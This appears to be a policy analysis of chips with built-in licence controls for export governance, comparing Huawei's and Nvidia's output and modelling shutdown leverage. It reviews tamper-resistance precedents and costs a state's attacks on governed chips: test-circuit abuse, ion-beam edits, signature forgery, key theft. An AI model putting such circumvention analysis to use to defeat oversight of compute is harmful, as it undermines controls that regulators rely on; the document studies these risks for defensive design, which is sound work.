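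Huawei's best chip is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950, and Epoch expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. The first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024 is due at the end of 2028. Huawei has since moved up the launch of another chip, the Ascend 960DT, which should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, according to Ma (2026) in *China's chip push gains momentum*, an article in the state-run Global Times. But an earlier launch doesn't produce any more high-bandwidth memory, so it would increase the total computing power Huawei can produce only if the new chip delivered more computing power per gigabyte.

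Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Its largest system in 2026 links 8,192 of them, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Huawei's network can't let all the chips communicate at full speed at once, so performance depends on how well software keeps heavy traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei also plans to stack processor dies from 2030, using a technique it calls LogicFolding, to make up for the low density of SMIC's chips. Nvidia plans to stack denser dies from 2028.

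The prices give a rough ceiling for *v*, the value to a state of unlocking one governed chip. Epoch assumes an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. Matching one B300's 4-bit arithmetic would take 6.75 Ascends, costing $135,000. For work that depends on memory speed, two Ascends would be enough, costing $40,000. If a state could buy as many Ascends as it wanted, it would have little reason to spend more than $40,000 to $135,000 on unlocking a B300, except to save electricity and space. But Huawei can't make that many because Chinese HBM is scarce, so an unlocked chip could be worth more, which increases the incentive to attack governed chips.

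### What a shutdown would remove

Suppose a state holds governed chips with total computing power *G* and has ungoverned chips with total computing power *U*. If the regulator stops renewing licences and the mechanism works, the state loses

*G* / (*G* + *U*)

of its computing power. With *G* = 10 and *U* = 4, it loses 71%. With *U* = 20, it loses 33%. These inputs are illustrative and do not describe China, where *G* is close to zero because Nvidia does not yet sell chips with operating licences.

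*U* includes the ungoverned chips a state already has as well as those it produces. Every Nvidia chip already in China, legal or smuggled, would count as ungoverned until it wore out or became too slow to be worth the electricity. The first governed chips would add to a large ungoverned stock, so shutting them down soon after their introduction would achieve little.

A state that unlocks some of its governed chips loses even less in a shutdown. If *G* = 10 and *U* = 4 but the state has unlocked half its governed chips, a shutdown removes 5 out of 14 units, or 36%. It would lose almost the same share if it had unlocked nothing but made five times as many chips of its own. A government can therefore divide its money between laboratories to unlock chips and factories to make them, depending on what it costs to unlock a chip.

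On one reading of the formula, home production limits what controls can achieve, because making governed chips more secure cannot remove any of *U*. If *U* is twice *G*, even a perfect mechanism removes only a third of the state's computing power, and making the chips harder to break is a poor use of money.

The other reading is that controls work because of the present gap in chip production. If Chinese factories can supply only a few per cent of what Nvidia makes, a company that wants to offer AI to hundreds of millions of people needs foreign chips and would be hurt by losing them. The figures for 2026 favour this reading for AI use across the whole economy. The first reading fits better for a single military or research project, which might need only 100,000 H100-equivalents and could have first claim on domestic chips.

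*G* can also be too small for a shutdown to matter. With *G* = 1 and *U* = 4, a shutdown removes only 20% of the state's computing power. A regulator could increase its leverage by allowing more sales of governed chips, but this is risky because the mechanism might fail. If a state with *U* = 4 buys 10 units of governed chips, it has 14. If the mechanism works, a shutdown takes the state back to 4. If it fails, the state keeps all 14, and the regulator would have done better to ban the sales.

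### The H20 dispute and demand for Chinese chips

Controls may also increase *U* by making foreign chips less attractive. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, reducing its performance to comply with American rules. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the United States halted exports of the chip in April 2025 and reversed the decision about three months later. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to have tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or remote off-switches, but Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20.

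Nobody has shown that the H20 contained a hidden control. A mere proposal in Congress gave China's regulator a reason to object, so an actual licence system would give it a much stronger one. China had similar suspicions about Crypto AG, which turned out to be correct.

It is less clear that the proposal changed what the Chinese government did. Beijing also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips for reasons of industrial policy, and it later restricted a faster Nvidia chip, the H200. President Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China with a 25% tariff, but in July 2026 an American official told Congress that very few had arrived (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

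In August China began to license imports of H200 chips case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the American licences allowed each buyer up to about 100,000 chips, but that most of those had to stay outside mainland China. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so one company's full allowance would provide about 11% as much computing power as Huawei's 2026 output.

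Nvidia ended the arrangement itself. On 17 November, the day after the United States issued new export rules, its acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story, also treats the decision as Nvidia's own.

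Now that Nvidia's legal sales to mainland China have ended, a control mechanism in its chips can do little more to drive away legal buyers there. It would mainly affect smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies use abroad. If sales resumed, it would matter again what other chips these buyers could get. Epoch notes that Chinese laboratories still use Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

In the short run, extra demand for Chinese chips would probably raise prices more than output. Popa reports that Huawei and three other Chinese chip companies raised their prices by 20% to 50% in September as memory costs rose. They were already short of HBM, so more customers would not have raised their output. Over several years, the effect could be larger. Steady sales would pay for new factories, and programmers who had to use Ascend chips would find and fix faults in Huawei's software. Nvidia's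 software improved through such feedback from leading AI companies, and Epoch thinks Huawei's could too.

### The narrowing window

Ansari describes a narrowing window for hardware governance, which closes as advanced chipmaking spreads beyond a few companies. Epoch's figures suggest that the window is narrowing slowly if Huawei's output is compared with Nvidia's, but could narrow quickly if Huawei's output is measured on its own. Huawei may still be far behind Nvidia in 2030, but if Chinese memory production grows as fast as in Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei's annual output will be 14 to 20 times its 2026 level. China could then have enough ungoverned chips for many large projects, even if American companies had far more.

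Governed chips would also take years to develop and deploy. If development began in 2027 and took the 18 months to four years that CNAS estimated, the first hardened chips would go on sale between the middle of 2028 and 2031. Replacing the ungoverned chips already in use would take several more years. A policy that depends on the present gap would therefore take full effect in the early 2030s, after Epoch's forecast ends and at a time when LogicFolding or a Chinese EUV machine might begin to matter.

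Other countries could eventually avoid American licences by buying ungoverned chips from China instead of making their own. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported in September that Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. Huawei has few chips to export because Chinese customers want more than it can make, so large sales abroad will have to wait until it has a surplus.

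## How defences meant to resist states have been tested and designed

As long as Chinese factories can't make enough accelerators, a state has good reason to try unlocking governed ones. Whether it succeeds depends on defences that mostly don't exist yet. O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to physical attack by well-resourced actors, possibly including states, as an open challenge, and nobody has publicly tested any design for AI chips against a state's laboratory. In other industries, makers of bank security modules, nuclear seals and exported weapons have long had to plan for attackers stronger than pirates, and outsiders have tested or audited some of their work.

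### IBM's 4758 security module

In the late 1990s IBM began selling the 4758, a security module on a plug-in card that banks used to guard the keys that protected cash-machine PINs. Its designers assumed that an attacker would own the card and have good instruments. They wrapped the electronics in a mesh of fine wires and set the package in resin, so that drilling or cutting through would disturb a wire. Sensors watched for abnormal voltages, X-rays and extreme temperatures, including cold, because a chilled memory chip can hold its contents for a while without power. An attacker could otherwise freeze the card, cut the power and read the keys. If a sensor tripped, the card erased its keys and stopped working permanently. In 1998 the 4758 became the first product to reach level 4, the highest in the US government's standard for cryptographic modules.

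Nobody has publicly reported a physical break of the 4758, but in 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted its keys through the software interface that bank computers used. The software let a user with a particular permission create weak keys. Bond and Clayton had the card create 16,384 of them and encrypt the same text under each. A key of that type has 2⁵⁶ possible values, but they needed to find only one of the 16,384, so they could expect to succeed after about 2⁴² guesses. They could then have the card export its stronger keys, encrypted under the one they had found. The attack took about 20 minutes with the card and two days of guessing on a $995 circuit board.

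IBM corrected the software in early 2002. The level 4 certificate covered only the hardware and the firmware that loads programs onto it, not the banking software. A governed chip could have the same gap if its designers built an excellent enclosure but made a mistake in the code that handles licences. An attacker would then need about as much money as Huang did for the first Xbox.

The 4758's record against physical attacks is encouraging, but the card faced easier conditions. Banks kept the cards in guarded rooms, and few researchers had a reason to buy several and cut them up. A state that had broken one would have kept quiet. The card also held a slow processor that produced little heat, whereas an H100 can draw 700 watts, and that heat has to escape through whatever surrounds the chip. Petrie and Aarne therefore made compatibility with air and liquid cooling one of their goals for their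 own enclosure.

### Seals and exported weapons

A seal is meant to show an inspector that someone has opened a container, not to keep people out. An attacker defeats it by opening and resealing the container without the inspector noticing. In 1997 Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reported that it had defeated all 94 types of seal it studied, using quick and cheap methods. The team's later totals covered 244 types, including some for nuclear safeguards. One practised person needed a median of 43 seconds and $5 worth of tools and supplies to defeat a seal. The median time to devise the attack was 12 minutes.

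These results apply to seals as inspectors ordinarily checked them. Johnston argued that modest design changes and better training would have exposed many of the attacks. Most of the seals were also cheap, and the maker of a $30,000 chip could afford something better. Still, several governments and companies had relied on these seals for important purposes, apparently without anyone making even a brief attempt to defeat them.

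Exported weapons are a closer match for governed chips because the buyer is a government that owns the equipment, has its own laboratories and can spend years attacking it. Since 1999, the Pentagon has required weapons developers to consider anti-tamper protection, such as encrypted software and protective coatings on chips, in case a buyer or a battlefield enemy tries to copy the technology.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2004 that this policy was hard to carry out. Programme managers reached different conclusions about which technologies needed protection. They treated protection as an extra requirement, and adding it raised costs and delayed some programmes. Protection was hardest to add to weapons already in design or production, and one programme settled for less secure alternatives after struggling with the techniques.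 In 2008, the GAO found that the Pentagon still had no department-wide direction for the policy.

Chipmakers would face similar pressures. Aarne and Petrie expect companies hurrying to release a chip to cut back on security testing, and point out that customers are poorly equipped to judge how secure the chip is. A military customer struggled to get protection added in time despite a legal requirement and a large budget, so a voluntary scheme for AI chips would probably do worse.

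The Pentagon also aims for less than permanent secrecy, because a defence that delays copying until newer technology is ready achieves much of its purpose. The same reasoning applies to AI chips. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. A lock that held for five or six years could therefore be enough to keep a chip out of frontier training, even if a state eventually broke it.

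These cases are better precedents than DRM in one respect, because IBM and the Pentagon were trying to stop people with laboratories. Microsoft planned the Xbox One's defences around attackers who would spend little, so the console's record is little guide to what a designer could do with a larger budget. But outsiders can learn much less about how well the IBM and Pentagon defences worked. When someone breaks a console, the method is often online within days. The Pentagon classifies its anti-tamper techniques and the results of its own teams' attacks on them, so the GAO's public reports cover management and don't show whether the protection works. A foreign laboratory that had opened an American missile would keep its success secret, and the United States might too if it found out. The lack of known failures is therefore almost no evidence that the protection has held.

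### Thousands of locks on one chip

In Petrie's off-switch, each of the thousands of licence-checking circuits, or "security blocks", keeps a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers up. For each licence, the block generates a new 128-bit random number and sends it to the regulator, who signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its wiring and, if the signature is valid, adds to the allowance. Every operation uses one unit. When the allowance runs out, the block stops doing some small but necessary job, such as deciding whether a packet of data goes left or right.

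Petrie recommends putting the security transistors right beside the ones they control. This makes the blocks harder to cut out, because a slip of the ion beam would ruin both sets.

In theory, the blocks would take up little of the chip. The smallest published circuit for the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm (ECDSA), the type of signature Petrie chose, has about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, with some allowance for the rest of the block, each block would need about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

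Ansari thinks the budget of 40,000 transistors "appears tight" once a designer has added protection against glitching and power measurement, which takes up a good deal of area in payment terminals and smartcards. The objection is only partly right, because blocks that store no secret don't need the circuits that disguise power consumption. They do need glitch detectors and duplicate counters, both of which Petrie recommends. Even if these made each block five times as large, 10,000 blocks would use only 2.5% of the transistors. Petrie and Aarne guess that a governance mechanism could add 1–2% to the cost of an accelerator in typical circumstances, or 5% if regulations required it. Larger blocks would therefore be a commercial drawback but wouldn't make the design impractical.

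Anything the blocks share is a more serious worry. Chips contain test circuits that the factory uses to set and read their internal registers. If an attacker switched these back on, they might be able to write a huge allowance into every block at once, defeating all 10,000 with a single attack. Petrie asks for an audit of the layout to ensure that several blocks guard every route through the chip. The audit would also have to cover the test circuits, the clock and the power supply.

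The regulator would also have to sign a large number of licences. Petrie wants several independent parties to approve each use of the signing key, so that no single thief could use it. In a calculation about random numbers, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which would require 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. At that rate, the parties would have to use computers to approve requests automatically, and a computer that is always running is easier to attack than a key in a safe. The regulator could sign many requests at once, but each block would then need extra circuitry to check that its own request was in the batch.

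Ansari reports an assessment that on-chip mechanisms have low technological readiness and no functional prototype, and classes hardware off-switches as still needing research and development.

### A sealed enclosure and checks at the factory

The flexHEG proposal instead relies on a single "guarantee processor" in a protective enclosure. In the most thorough version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through this processor. Ansari thinks this is easier to harden than Petrie's blocks because the designer can concentrate all the defences on one boundary, but an attacker also has only one boundary to cross. It is also unclear how much the guarantee processor would slow the accelerator.

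The tamper-responsive enclosure that Petrie and Aarne want for defence against overt attackers would work much like the 4758's, but a data centre has far more devices, so false alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose an owner has 100,000 accelerators worth $30,000 each, and one enclosure in 1,000 triggers by mistake each year. The owner would lose 100 working chips a year, worth $3 million. The manufacturer could make the sensors less sensitive, but that would also help attackers. Repairs would also be harder, because a technician opening the enclosure would trigger the same response as an attacker.

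Aarne and Petrie admit that physical protection is a much less established science than cryptography. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program does what its designer intended, but there is no comparable proof for an enclosure made of resin and wire. They suggest that rival states design a new enclosure together, justifying each choice, or put one enclosure inside another, with a different bloc responsible for each. This could work for a treaty, but China has no reason to help design an enclosure that enforces American export controls.

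A sound design is of little use if someone alters the chips during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras and resident observers at the factory, independent testing, and tamper-evident packaging for transport between sites. Inspectors would also test about one in 1,000 finished devices, chosen at random, much more closely, including detailed imaging of some of the chips.

If each device has a probability *p* of selection and an attacker has altered *n* of them, the chance that inspectors select at least one altered device is

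1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 1/1,000 and *n* = 1,000, the chance of selecting at least one altered chip is 63%. (Aarne and Petrie's footnote describes the formula as the chance of selecting none, but their conclusion is correct.) The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise only a fraction *d*, *p* becomes *p* × *d*.

| Altered chips | Chance of detection if inspectors recognise every alteration | Chance if they recognise half |
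|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% |

Sampling is therefore good at catching the sabotage that would matter most for training, because that sabotage requires a very large number of altered chips, but it is poor at catching a few. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker who wants to steal a powerful AI model may need only one compromised device. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered chips, inspectors would have to test about one chip in 34, and some of the tests destroy the chip.

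The weak point is *d*. It would be zero for a backdoor in the approved design, so a larger sample wouldn't help. Factory sampling also can't detect anything an owner does after delivery, which is the main concern under export controls.

### Signatures after December 2026

Both designs assume that nobody can forge a signature. That assumption became less safe on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were unrelated to the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers.

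Three days earlier the NSA had urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum algorithms immediately. Its advisory told them to look for several older methods, including ECDSA on elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, two large ones. Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, inferred from the advisory in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the common 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", while P-384 might do as a stopgap. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) cautioned that the NSA tends to recommend only one algorithm of each kind, so an algorithm left off the list isn't necessarily insecure. But Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses elliptic curves or RSA, another common method. His post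 is quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

Petrie's main design uses ECDSA and doesn't specify a curve. If Valsorda is right and a designer chose a 256-bit curve, an attacker might be able to calculate the regulator's private key from the public key in the chip. This would be a class break equivalent to stealing the licence-signing key, and it would need neither a laboratory nor an insider. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. That limits the damage from a theft, but an attacker who can calculate keys would only have to repeat the calculation for each batch. It is not public whether the new attacks can do this or what they cost to run.

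Petrie's design fixes the public key in the chip's wiring so that nobody can substitute another, and the signature-checking circuit is just as permanent, so the manufacturer couldn't repair either. This now looks like a serious drawback. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reported the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concluded that the ability to change algorithms is a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. A chip that can accept a new algorithm is easier to repair, but attackers can target its update system.

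Post-quantum signatures would be harder to fit into the blocks. The main standard, ML-DSA, has signatures of at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA on a 256-bit curve. Ordinary on-chip memory uses six transistors per bit, so just storing even the smallest ML-DSA signature would take about 116,000 transistors, nearly three times Petrie's budget for a whole block. A circuit might avoid this by processing the signature as it arrived. Many blocks could also share one checker, but they would lose the independence that makes the design hard to attack. Ansari's doubt about the transistor budget therefore applies much more strongly to a post-quantum version than to the original.

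Petrie foresaw that an algorithm might fail and recommended mixing several types of block. Some would use AES, a cipher in which the regulator and the chip share a secret key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported a new attack on a shortened version of AES and a much more damaging one on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature. Neither attack affected systems in use. Full AES still looks sound, but a block that relies on it has to store the key, which an attacker with a laser or a microprobe can try to read.

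Another type of block uses no cryptography. The chip and the regulator share 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence has to reveal 50 of them, at positions the chip picks at random. After 100 licences, an attacker who had recorded them all would know up to half the bits. They would have to guess about 25 of the next 50, which Petrie calculates would take roughly a year at one guess per second. That estimate is too long if the chip picks new positions after each wrong guess. The attacker would then have a 75% chance of getting each bit right, because they would know half the bits and guess half of the rest correctly. The chance of getting all 50 right is 0.75⁵⁰, about 1 in 1.8 million, so success would take three weeks on average at one guess per second. The designer could fix this by storing more secret bits.

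Mixing block types helps only if each type can stop the chip by itself. If 8,000 of 10,000 blocks used ECDSA and the chip could still run, though poorly, without the other 2,000, one method of forging ECDSA signatures would defeat the control.

### The cost of unlocking 100,000 chips

If the signatures hold, the keys stay secret and the firmware has no exploitable bugs, a state would have to attack the chips one at a time. Ansari writes that such invasive attacks "do not scale", even for a highly capable state. That claim is the main reason to think a governed chip could withstand a state, so it should be checked with a calculation.

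Let *F* be the fixed cost of developing the attack and equipping the laboratories, *c* the cost of each attempt, *y* the share of attempts that succeed, and *V* the value of a chip. A failed attempt ruins the chip. To end up with *N* unlocked chips, the state has to make *N*/*y* attempts and loses *N*(1 − *y*)/*y* chips on the way. The total cost is

*F* + *N* × *c* / *y* + *N* × (1 − *y*) × *V* / *y*

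All the inputs below are assumptions, because nobody has published figures for an attack of this kind. *N* is 100,000, *F* is $500 million and *V* is $30,000.

| Assumed difficulty | Cost per attempt (*c*) | Success rate (*y*) | Chips ruined | Total cost | Cost per unlocked chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | $1,000 | 90% | 11,000 | $0.9 billion | $9,400 |
| Moderate | $10,000 | 70% | 43,000 | $3.2 billion | $32,100 |
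| Hard | $100,000 | 50% | 100,000 | $23.5 billion | $235,000 |

The easy case costs slightly less than the $1 billion that RAND allows for the largest state operations, and it is cheaper than making chips at home. At the price Epoch assumes, Huawei chips that match one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic cost about $39,000. If unlocking a chip cost $9,400, a state would unlock it. If unlocking cost $235,000, the state would buy from Huawei instead, provided Huawei had enough chips to sell. In the moderate case, the two costs are close enough that the shortage of Chinese memory could determine which option a state chooses.

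Fixed costs make small operations expensive. With the easy inputs, unlocking 1,000 chips would cost about $504,000 per chip, while unlocking a million would cost about $4,900 per chip. In this sense invasive attacks scale rather well. Each additional chip raises the total cost, but it also gives the state more computing power.

The time needed isn't prohibitive either. If an ion-beam instrument costs $5 million, *F* would buy 100 of them. If each ran 6,000 hours a year and took five hours per edit, together they could make 120,000 attempts a year and unlock about 108,000 chips at a 90% success rate. A state would have trouble finding and training the operators, and export controls might keep it from buying the instruments. Still, this is a large industrial project like running a chip factory, but much smaller.

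Whether Ansari's claim holds thus depends on the chip. It is probably wrong for a chip with a single licence check that a few cuts could disable. For such a chip, *c* might be in the low thousands of dollars, going by the prices EAG Laboratories advertised for editing customers' 7 nm chips. A state would have to map the circuit first, but that is a fixed cost.

The claim looks right for Petrie's design. Disabling just over half of 10,000 blocks takes about 5,000 edits. At an hour each and an assumed $300 an hour, one attempt would cost $1.5 million. If 99.99% of the edits succeeded and any failure ruined the chip, about 61% of chips would survive all 5,000, and each unlocked chip would cost about $2.5 million. If 99.9% succeeded, fewer than one chip in 100 would survive, and the ruined chips alone would cost over $4 million per success. No state would pay that much for an H100. A state would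 instead look for a connection that the blocks share, a way to forge a signature or someone to sell it the key.

### Tamper evidence and tamper response

Ansari's standard for states, that an attack need only leave evidence, is reasonable for a treaty. A state that tampered with its own chips would risk inspectors finding damaged housings or chips missing from a register. Sampling also helps inspectors, because a state that wants 10,000 unlocked chips has to hide 10,000 altered housings. If inspectors examined 1% of the chips at random, they would almost certainly come across an altered one. They would also have to recognise it, and the Los Alamos team's attacks left nothing that an ordinary inspection would pick up. Good reference images and trained inspectors therefore probably matter as much as the seal.

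Export controls usually involve no inspectors, and tamper evidence can deter a state only through the penalties it expects if caught. Those penalties are close to zero for a state that has signed no agreement and is already under sanctions.

Tamper response raises the cost per unlocked chip by lowering the success rate. In the easy case, an enclosure that cut the success rate from 90% to 50% would raise that cost from $9,400 to $37,000, with each attempt still costing $1,000. At 20%, it would be $130,000. Most of the increase is the price of the chips that destroy themselves. An enclosure could therefore make Huawei's chips the better buy without stopping every attempt. But a state can practise, and what it learns on the first 1,000 chips will push the success rate back up for the rest. Only tests by people with similar skills and instruments could show where the rate would settle.

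A treaty might need both kinds of protection, because a state that complies for years can later stop complying. Tamper evidence would then provide warning. With 100 instruments, the state in the example could attack about 10,000 chips in a month. Inspectors who visited monthly, or were refused entry, would know something was wrong before the state had unlocked more than about a tenth of a 100,000-chip fleet.
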